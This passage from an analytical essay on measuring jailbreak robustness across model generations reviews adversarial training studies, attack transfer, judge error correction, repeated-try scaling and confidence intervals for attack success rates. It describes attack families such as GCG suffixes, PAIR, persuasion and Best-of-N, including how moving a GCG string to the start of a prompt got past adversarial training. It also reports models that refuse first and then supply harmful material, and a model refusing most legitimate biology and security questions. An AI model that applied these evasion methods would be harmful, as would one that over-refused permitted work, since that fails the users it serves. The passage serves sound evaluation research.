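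They used this material to build four kinds of training data: direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble each of these. They trained copies of a small Llama 2 model on different parts of this data, plus the same general instruction data, and tested every copy on the same attacks. The first three columns of results show attack success rates, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

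| Safety data in training | Direct requests | Forum jailbreaks | Mined tactics | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
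| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on direct requests almost eliminated harmful replies to them, but mined tactics for disguising requests still worked 57.5% of the time. This is close to a laboratory demonstration of mismatched generalisation, because the model learned to refuse plainly worded requests but often failed to refuse similar ones in disguise.

The gain carried over better from disguised requests to direct ones than the other way around. Training only on disguised requests cut the success rate of direct ones by about two thirds, from 59.1% to 20.8%, whereas training on direct requests cut the success of mined tactics by only a fifth. A disguised request still contains the harmful content, so learning to find it there also helps with direct requests, while training only on direct requests gives a model no practice at recognizing disguised ones.

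Training on the older public data gave an even narrower gain. That data included forum jailbreaks gathered by Shen and colleagues, and the success rate of jailbreaks from that source fell from 66.0% to 27.3%. The success rate of mined tactics barely changed, and direct requests succeeded slightly more often than before. A developer who tested this model only on the forum jailbreaks would have reported a large improvement, even though there was almost none on the other tests.

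Yet the model trained on all four kinds of data did better on the forum jailbreaks, at 14.0%, than the model trained on such jailbreaks. Training on a wide range of tactics gave more protection than training on similar prompts. The forum prompts were not entirely new to this model, though, because the mined conversations probably included similar ones that users had pasted in. The 1.7% for mined tactics is even weaker evidence about unseen attacks, because Jiang and colleagues generated those test prompts in the same way as the training prompts.

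Without harmless examples in its training, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It was also more vulnerable to the forum jailbreaks, at 36.7% compared with 14.0% when the examples were included. If every elaborate prompt in training is harmful, a model can do well just by refusing elaborate prompts. Including harmless look-alikes makes that strategy fail. But they also doubled the amount of safety data, which may account for some of the improvement.

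Training a model to recognise an attack's style can make that attack succeed less often without reducing the success of other attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses a prompt if it recognises either the harm in the request or the style of the attack, and that these are independent. At first it misses the harm half the time and recognises neither role-play nor ciphers, so both attacks succeed 50% of the time. If training teaches it to recognise 90% of role-play prompts by their style, role-play succeeds 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time, while ciphers still succeed 50% of the time. If training instead teaches it to recognise harm in disguised requests, so that it misses the harm in only 20% of role-play prompts and 30% of ciphers, the success rates fall to 20% and 30%.

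A developer who tested only role-play would choose the first kind of training, even though it gave no protection against ciphers. The largest gain in a table may therefore be the least likely to carry over, because a model can learn very quickly to resist an attack with a recognisable style. The quick fix that Xu and colleagues applied to two older models is consistent with this, since it worked best against attacks such as templates, which reuse the same wording.

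### Holding back an attack

One direct way to test carry-over is to train a model against one attack and then try another that it wasn't trained on. Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI did this with models ranging from 7.6 million to more than 11 billion parameters. They worked mostly with classifiers, which sort text into one of two categories, such as spam or not spam. An attack succeeds if it makes a classifier change a correct answer to a wrong one. Classifying text is much simpler than refusing harmful requests, but it makes clear which attacks succeeded.

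In each round of training, the researchers attacked the current model, added the attacked texts and their correct labels to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds.

All of the attacks in training added a short string of text to the end of the message. The main one, GCG, uses the model's internal gradients to choose the string. The researchers then held back several other attacks for testing:

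| Attack in training | Held-out attack | Did the gain carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | GCG with more search steps | Yes, at every model size |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker method that doesn't use gradients | Yes, at every model size |
| GCG | GCG string inserted near the end of the text | Mostly, in large models; less in small ones |
| GCG | GCG string placed at the start of the text | No, not reliably at any size |
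| Random strings | GCG | Partly, and more in small models |

The gain carried over to a different attack method that put its string in the same place, but not to the original method when the string moved to the start of the text. Most researchers group attacks by how they work, which would have led them to predict the opposite. The models had apparently learned something about where in the text attack strings appear. The test with the string at the start was expensive, so the researchers ran it only once for each model, but the failure was consistent across model sizes.

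*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a FAR.AI blog post about an earlier stage of the work, suggested that a model might learn to ignore the last few words of a message if they looked suspicious. This rule would work against any suspicious string at the end of a message, however it was produced, but not against one at the beginning.

The two publications report opposite effects of model size. In the blog post, training on random strings helped against GCG only in the larger models, and the researchers thought that small models couldn't grasp the general idea. In the later paper, small models benefited more. On one task, GCG's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%, while large models gained less. The paper suggests that small models use simpler methods, so a simple lesson is enough for them. Both explanations are plausible, but because they support opposite results,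 neither is a strong basis for predicting how the next, larger model will behave.

The better-supported advantage of size is that large models kept most of their gain when the attack string moved only a little way. This is evidence that more capable models can generalize more broadly from the same training, but no model coped well when the string moved all the way to the front. Howe and colleagues also found that, for a given model, attackers could keep up with additional defensive training while increasing their computing effort more slowly than the defender did, and that the defender fared even worse when the attack was new.

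It is unclear how far these results apply to chatbots. A spam filter only has to ignore an irrelevant string, but a jailbreak that uses persuasion or role-play rewrites the whole request, so the chatbot has no obvious part to ignore. I expect carry-over between such attacks to be harder to predict, though not necessarily smaller.

### Do different attacks use the same weakness?

Researchers could try to answer this question by looking inside a model. If all jailbreaks worked by disturbing the same internal feature, repairing that feature should protect against all of them, but if each method disturbed a different one, developers would have to repair each feature separately.

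In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They ran these on five open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed.

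Probes trained on examples of every attack method were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers had balanced the data, so random guessing would have scored 50%. They then took the ten most successful methods, left one out of training at a time, and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four models, depending on the model and the type of probe. It stayed between 74% and 79% on the fifth, Ministral, which the researchers describe as having had no safety fine-tuning.

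Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features. The low scores show that these probes found no simple, universal sign of a successful attack. But accuracy can understate what a probe learned. On three of the five models, no method succeeded more than 40% of the time, so successes and failures were probably much less balanced in the attempts with a held-out method than in the training data. A probe could rank the prompts correctly from weakest to strongest and still score below 50% if its threshold for predicting success was wrong.

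Another of their results suggests that the attacks have something in common. When the researchers used their best probes to adjust the models' internal activity on 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, average compliance fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 11.8%. If each jailbreak worked through an entirely separate feature, it would be odd for a probe trained on a mixture of jailbreaks to have such an effect on these requests. The researchers acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

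Angell and colleagues provide the main evidence for a common cause. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made with 33 strategies, to 20 open-weight models and collected ten replies to each prompt. For every pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They also measured how similarly the two models represent harmless prompts by checking whether both place the same prompts close together internally.

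When two models represented harmless prompts in very similar ways, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Similar models often come from the same developer, so shared safety training might explain this. To test this, the researchers trained some models to imitate other models' answers to only harmless requests. Jailbreaks written for an imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. Shared safety training can't explain that improvement, and the researchers argue that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, rather than merely a gap in safety training.

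The results of Angell and colleagues are good evidence about whether attacks transfer between models, but only indirectly relevant to whether a safety gain carries over between attacks. Two models could share a weakness to role-play and a separate weakness to ciphers. Role-play and cipher prompts would then transfer between the models, even if fixing the role-play weakness did nothing to fix the cipher weakness. The results are therefore compatible with those of Kirch and colleagues, who compared different attacks on the same model.

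The findings on similarity may also help explain why old jailbreak prompts can fail on a new model that is no safer than the previous one. If the new model represents text very differently, prompts written for the old model may no longer work on it.

### Reasoning about the request

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to work out what a request is for before it answers. In principle, this should carry over to new attacks better than training on particular prompts, because the model can consider the purpose of a request in any disguise it can understand. This is the idea behind Deliberative Alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute credits with part of the recent progress.

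OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it replies, resisted attacks much better than GPT-3.5 in Xu and colleagues' tests, but hiding a request inside an innocent-looking task still usually worked. Such a prompt gives the model a false purpose to reason about. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a very small test on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with this kind of training. One technique succeeded in one of seven harm categories, and a combination of techniques succeeded in five.

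To find out why newer models in their study had improved on some tests and declined on others, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2 on about 20,000 safety examples from a related project. After the training, the model was more resistant to all three of their automated jailbreak methods (GPTfuzz, PAIR and TAP), but it did worse on three classification tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and recognising questions that mean the same thing.

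The experiment shows that safety training can make a model worse at unrelated tasks, which may partly explain why some commercial updates got worse at classification. The loss may be avoidable, since the model's score on a general conversation test rose from 5.84 to 6.29 when Jiang and colleagues trained it on all four kinds of data. The decline in Qwen2 may not reflect poorer understanding. Liu and colleagues found that one version of GPT-3.5 did badly at classification partly because it often ignored the required answer format, and fine-tuning could have had a similar effect on Qwen2.

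The decline also does not imply that other jailbreaks became easier, since a model can misjudge the sentiment of a film review and still refuse to help with fraud. The experiment is mildly encouraging about jailbreaks, because one round of training helped against a template method and two adaptive searches. The gain carried over to all three if the 20,000 examples included nothing like them, but if the examples included similar attacks, the model may only have learned to resist the kinds it was trained on.

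## Is the new model more robust, or does it only look so?

A new model can have a lower ASR than its predecessor without being harder to break. It may reply less often, or the testers may have changed their definition of success, their judge or the number of times they attacked. Even when the testers change nothing, the same judge can make different mistakes when grading the two models.

### Models that do not reply

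Franco's results for the three Claude models look quite different if one leaves out the attempts that drew no reply at all:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, ASR over all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, ASR over answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, ASR over all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
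| Persuasion, ASR over answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The first row pools both attacks. The other rows imply that Opus 4.8 replied to about 84% of tree-search attempts and 98% of persuasion attempts, while Fable 5 replied to only about 52% and 61%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search comes mostly from declining to reply, and that the real difference among the three models is how they handle persuasion.

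The rate over all attempts is the right one for judging misuse risk, because an attacker who gets a blank reply has gained nothing, whatever caused the blank. The rate over answered attempts is more useful for guessing what would happen if the developer loosened its safeguards or an attacker got past them. But it is a poor basis for comparing two models, because they answered different prompts.

Suppose an old model answers all 100 prompts in a test and gives 10 harmful replies. The new model is identical except for a filter that blocks 50 of the prompts. If the filter stops five of the harmful replies, the new model's rate over answered prompts is five in 50, which is still 10%, although attackers get half as many harmful replies. If the filter stops none of them, the rate doubles to 10 in 50, or 20%, although the number of harmful replies is the same.

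Franco describes the gap under persuasion as a difference "among prompts they all answered", but each figure in the table covers all the requests that one model answered. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both models answered. Better still, testers could sort every request by whether each model gave no reply, a harmless reply or a harmful one. That would show whether Fable 5.1's extra harmful replies came from requests that Fable 5 did not answer.

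A rough calculation supports part of Franco's reading. Fable 5 left about 3,800 tree-search attempts unanswered. Its total would have matched Opus 4.8's if 7% of those had drawn harmful replies, which is a lower rate than among the tree-search attempts it did answer. It also left about 3,000 persuasion attempts unanswered. Again, about 7% of them would have had to succeed for it to match Opus 4.8, but that is nearly ten times the rate among the persuasion attempts it answered. So missing replies could easily account for the tree-search gap. They could account for the persuasion gap only if the unanswered prompts were mostly the most dangerous ones, as they would be if a good filter had blocked them.

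The paper also contradicts itself on this point. Its limitations section gives the tree-search gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among answered attempts as "exactly zero", but its table lists 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Franco uses the supposed zero to argue that a stronger attacking model cannot explain Fable 5.1's results. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because Fable 5.1's rate was about 14 times Fable 5's under persuasion but only 1.2 times under tree search.

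Many of Franco's blanks may have come from a filter rather than the model, though the study does not identify their cause and nobody outside Anthropic can be sure of it. *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's developer guide, explains that both Fable models have safety classifiers, programs that screen requests and can stop them. When a classifier stops a request before any output, the response is empty and labeled as a refusal. Opus 4.8 may have had some filtering too, because Anthropic's models since Claude 4 have had classifiers that can cut off a reply.

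Testers can often tell whether the model refused a request or a classifier blocked it. Both outcomes carry the same general label, but Anthropic provides a second field that identifies the classifier responsible for a block. Testers who store that field can count refusals and blocks separately.

### Refusing harmless requests too

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Fable 5 refused far less than that overall, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI found it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. It must therefore have refused more than a third of the questions. It also refused about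 35% of the long practical tasks in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam.

These refusals are further evidence that a filter on cybersecurity topics caused the near-zero success rates of every kind of cybersecurity attack in Franco's tests of Fable 5. Such a filter gives real protection, but it also blocks honest questions from security engineers. A developer can easily remove it, and customer complaints are a reason to do so.

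Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger its classifiers. It charges for early refusals in three categories, including biology, because it measures few false alarms there. It does not charge for early refusals in cybersecurity or general harms, which suggests that false alarms are most common in those areas.

The remedy is to test each generation on harmless requests about the same subjects as the harmful ones. Artificial Analysis's index does this, matching harmful and harmless requests by type of harm. If a new model replies to fewer attacks and still answers the harmless requests, it has become better at telling them apart. If it replies to fewer of both, it has mostly become more cautious in general. Franco sent only harmful requests, so the study cannot show which explanation accounts for Fable 5's lack of replies, or whether Fable 5.1 became more useful by replying more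 often.

### What counts as a success

The first version of Mitra's Gemma study counted every reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack. The revised version also requires the reply to be harmful, and reports both rates:

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not refused, attacks developed against this model | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmful, attacks developed against this model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
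| Not refused, replayed attacks | 49–52% | not given | 44–46% | 14–18% |
| Harmful, replayed attacks | 4.7–7.9% | not given | 4.5–6.7% | 1.4–2.8% |

The old criterion overstated harmful success by a factor of 2 to 3 for attacks developed against the model itself and 6 to 16 for replayed attacks. Under the new criterion, the order of the four generations stayed the same, but other conclusions changed. Gemma 2's improvement over Gemma 1 shrank from about 14 points to 2.3, and Mitra calls the two models indistinguishable. Replayed attacks, which had appeared to work about half the time on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, hardly worked at all under the new criterion.

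Copyright is an extreme case. The first version of the paper reported a 100% success rate for every generation, which would mean Google had made no progress. Under the new criterion, the rates range from 15.7% to 34.3%. Gemma nearly always replied to these prompts, but most of the replies contained nothing that the judge rated harmful.

Mitra's search encouraged relevant but harmless answers by giving them partial credit. The prompts it found are good at avoiding refusals. Some use encodings, and a model that misreads one may reply with a harmless remark about something else.

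Counting refusals can also miss successful attacks. Franco read a sample of successful persuasion attacks against Fable 5.1. In about a fifth of them, the model's response opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful material. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the tactics as things to recognise. A rule that searches for stock refusal phrases, or a person who reads only the opening lines, would record these attacks as failures. If a new generation more often opens with a polite refusal before complying, its non-refusal rate will fall while the harm stays the same.

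Failure First's *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* gives three attack success rates for one set of 5,865 results: 21.9% by its strict criterion, 34.2% by its broad one and 43.0% for what it calls functionally dangerous replies. A developer who used the broad criterion for one release and the strict one for the next could report a 12-point fall without changing the model.

Some attacks are counted as successes when the model has only answered a harmless request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests labeled harmful and found questions about tips for using adult dating apps and how paid adult websites work. They judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. On a test like this, a new model that has stopped refusing reasonable questions will look less safe than the old one. Testers can avoid this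 by checking the requests against a written policy before running any attacks, and by keeping both the requests and the definition of success the same across generations.

### How strict should the judge be?

Franco's panel of five models allows a rare check on this, because the study kept every judge's vote. These are the success rates for tree search and persuasion together, depending on how many judges must call a reply harmful:

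| Model | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes (used in the study) | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest overall rate no matter how many of the five judges must agree. The order of the other two models depends on that number. Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1's rate is three times Opus 4.8's if all five judges must agree.

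The order changes because Opus 4.8 gave more borderline replies. About 4.2% of attempts against it drew a reply that two or three judges called harmful, compared with 1.6% for Fable 5.1. There is a strong reason to prefer Opus 4.8 if only clear-cut cases matter, but little reason for anyone who considers the borderline replies dangerous. Franco rightly advises quoting this comparison together with the rule for counting a reply as harmful.

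The judges also differed greatly in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of the flagged replies as harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, and the other three between 58% and 67%. Since Gemini usually voted no, a reply often needed all four other votes to reach four, so the last column depends heavily on Gemini alone.

Franco argues that because the panel was the same throughout, any bias in it moves every model's rate in the same direction and leaves the gaps between models unchanged. The table is evidence against this. Going from four votes to five cuts Opus 4.8's rate by a factor of 4.2 and Fable 5.1's by 2, factors that Franco wrongly calls similar.

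Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they don't make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels of replies from four open-weight models. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, their accuracy was often close to the 50% that guessing would give.

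That finding sounds worse than it is. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges were also older and smaller than the models on Franco's panel. Still, flagged replies are the ones that determine an ASR, and people confirmed only 1,437 of the 6,642, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

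### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct for it. Two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that researchers also use for diagnostic and screening tests:

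*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and marks 8% of attacks as successful. The true success rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 35 draw harmful replies, and the judge catches about 32 of them. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other 965, or about 48, so most of the 80 recorded successes are mistakes even though the judge is right about 95% of the time.

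At low success rates, specificity matters far more than sensitivity because nearly all the replies are harmless. Specificity also has to be measured on replies to the attack in question. Franco's panel confirmed only 0.17% of the static disguises against Opus 4.8 as successful. With a specificity of 95%, the formula would give a negative success rate, which is impossible, so the study's scoring must have been far more specific on those replies.

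People have to label a sample of replies by hand to estimate the two numbers. Lee and colleagues provide a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from this sample. In the example above, if the specificity is estimated from 100 harmless replies, the corrected rate of 3.5% is uncertain by about five points either way, however many attacks the testers run. With 1,000 harmless replies, the uncertainty falls to about 1.5 points. If the judge hasn't been checked thoroughly, this uncertainty could easily hide a gain of two or three points.

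### One judge, two generations

Using the same judge for both generations isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because the judge can be more accurate on one than on the other. Checking that its overall accuracy is the same isn't enough either, because it can make different kinds of errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate is 60% for the first system, where the judge tends to mistake harmless replies for harmful ones, and 46% for the second, where it more often misses harmful replies.

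Judges can be more accurate on one model's replies than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. The difference between models changed with some attacks, so a single correction for each model may not be enough.

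A change in the type of harm can have the same effect. A larger Llama model checked the small Llama judge's verdicts of "harmful" for Mitra. It confirmed 74% of them overall, but the rate varied by type of harm, with 18 of 21 confirmed for cybercrime, 6 of 9 for misinformation and 5 of 10 for copyright. Most of the successful attacks on Gemma 4 concerned misinformation and copyright, while a large share of those on Gemma 3 concerned cybercrime. If these small samples are representative, the judge exaggerated Gemma 4's failures more than Gemma 3's, and the real improvement was larger than the reported one.

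The two Llama judges had a kappa of only 0.15 on harm. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. It is this low partly because Mitra picked the 52 replies in this audit for their high scores. The small judge had called nearly all of them harmful, so chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement. The audit is a reason to be cautious about the individual percentages, but without human labels it cannot establish which judge was right.

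Correcting for a judge's errors on one model by using its specificity on another can make a comparison worse. In the earlier example, the judge reports 8% for the old model when the true rate is 3.5%. The new model's true rate is also 3.5%, but its refusals are plainer, so the judge's specificity is 98% on its replies, compared with 95% on the old model's. The judge reports 5.1% for the new model, an apparent gain of 2.9 points. If the testers correct both figures with the old model's specificity, they get 3.5% for the old model and 0.1% for the new one. This correction increases the false gain to 3.4 points and makes it look more scientific.

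*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of failure in real data. Two judges marked exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. A comparison that corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to judging harm, although that is a different task from marking an exam.

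Fiedler recommends having people label a sample of replies from each model, and publishing the judge's quality for each model before relying on any correction. Quality here is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction formula. When the judge is poor, the denominator is small and magnifies any error in the numerator, so the correction is least trustworthy. For jailbreaks, the testers would also need separate samples for the main attack families. This is a lot of work, but most of it is reading, and they could limit it to the comparisons they intend to base a claim on.

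### With or without the filters

Testers can sometimes compare a model with and without its classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists the same specifications for both models, but only Fable 5 has the classifiers. Someone with access to both could measure what the classifiers add by testing each model with the same attacks.

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge of dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Testing with the safeguards in place shows what users can get today, and testing without them shows what users could get if the safeguards failed. Having both results for each generation would also show whether the model itself or the safeguards around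 it had changed.

Franco writes that the study does not model the filters of a finished product. But if Anthropic's classifiers caused many of the blank replies, the tests did include some of those filters. Even a careful tester can be unsure whether they are testing the model alone or the model with filters.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a prompt, Anthropic's own apps automatically passed it to Opus 4.8. In Franco's tests, attacks on cybersecurity succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.3% on Fable 5. Someone using the apps might therefore get a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 to a question that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. Franco did not test the two models together, so nobody knows how often this would happen. The article adds that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a test result may be out of date.

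### Which attacks, and how many tries?

In some comparisons, the attacker changes along with the target. Franco, for example, changed the attacking model before the tests on Fable 5.1. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different attacks. The version of HarmBench on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page sends each harmful request as it is, while the original wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different judge. A developer could truthfully report HarmBench scores for two generations even though one score measures refusal of plain requests and the other measures resistance to jailbreaks.

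How models rank can also depend on whether an attack is a single message or a conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The models ranked in a different order on each test.

The number of tries can matter more than any of this. If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

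Real tries are not independent, because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. A model that has refused a request 50 times will probably refuse it again. Here are three invented models, each with an average success rate of 1% on a single try:

| How the successes are spread | One try | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance each time | 1% | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance each time, the rest have none | 1% | 10% |
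| One request in a hundred always works, the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied this mathematically and on real models. For a single prompt with a fixed chance of success, the probability that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, as in the first row. Averaged over prompts of varying difficulty, it can shrink far more slowly, because attacks on a few very safe prompts keep failing for many tries. They found that adding an adversarial string to the prompt could restore the exponential pattern on a small Llama model, while a stronger OpenAI model still showed the slower one. A few tries are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve with many, and the error may differ between an older, weaker model and its successor.

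A new model can be safer than the old one on a single try but less safe after many. Suppose 2% of requests always work on the old model and the rest never do, while every request has an independent 1% chance of working on each try with the new model. On a single try, the expected success rate is 2% for the old model and 1% for the new one. After 100 tries per request, the share that has worked at least once is still 2% for the old model but about 63% for the new one.

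The randomness of a model's replies can have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to small Llama 2 models at many randomness settings. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with the randomness. In another test, they repeated plain requests 50 times at a very random setting and got at least one success for 83% of them. That is close to the 88% that another study reported for its best jailbreak on the same model, though with a different judge. If a developer changes the default randomness between releases, the ASR over many tries can change even if the training stays the same.

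More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, it will record a success for about 63% of requests even when all 100 replies to each request are harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and can try up to 10,000 times. In one comparison on a small Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

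A fair test gives both generations the same number of tries at default settings and reports the success rate after one try, ten, 100 and so on. It should count messages as well as attempts. In Franco's study, one PAIR attempt used up to 96 messages (12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams), while one persuasion attempt was a single message.

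## How much can a handful of trials in one cell show?

A handful of trials shows very little. An attack that fails five times out of five on a new model may still work about half the time. In a small test, luck alone can produce a large apparent gain or hide a real one, even with a faultless judge and the same number of tries for both models. Sorting attacks into families makes this worse, because a study with hundreds of attempts may have only five or ten in each cell.

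### From a count to a range

Suppose every attempt in a cell has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened on the other attempts. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is

*P(k) = C(n,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

Here *C(n,k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. For example, if an attack that works 30% of the time is tried five times, it fails all five times with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

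Testers have to work backward from the count to *p*. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, contains the rates reasonably compatible with the count. Its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would. If testers repeated the test many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. When there are no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

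| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 4 of 25 | 16% | 5% to 36% |
| 9 of 25 | 36% | 18% to 57% |
| 0 of 64 | 0% | 0% to 5.6% |

Five successes in five trials are not enough to conclude that an attack works more than half the time. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, notes that even when every trial succeeds, it takes at least six trials for the lower limit of the confidence interval to exceed one half.

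Many researchers use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended it for language model tests, mostly with large question sets in mind. For 3 successes in 5, it gives a range of 17% to 103%. For 0 in 5, the range has zero width, even though five failures don't prove that the attack never works.

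Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did much worse. They accept that it works for thousands of questions, but see no reason to use it when better methods are just as easy. They also find the exact interval wider than necessary, and prefer either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian one. For 0 successes in 5, the upper limits are 43% (Wilson), 46% (Bayesian, assuming at the outset that all rates are equally likely) and 52% (exact).

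Later comparisons mostly support them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time on simulated yes-or-no data, compared with 83.7% for a standard t-interval. But *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage could drop to 89% in an extreme case, with 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. By symmetry, the same happens at 5%, which is a common attack success rate. The exact interval's coverage almost never fell below 95%. For a safety claim, an upper limit that is too low is worse than one that is too high, so the exact interval seems the better choice even though it is wider. With 64 attempts and no successes, the choice hardly matters, since the upper limit is 5.7% with Wilson and 5.6% with the exact method.

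### When nothing works

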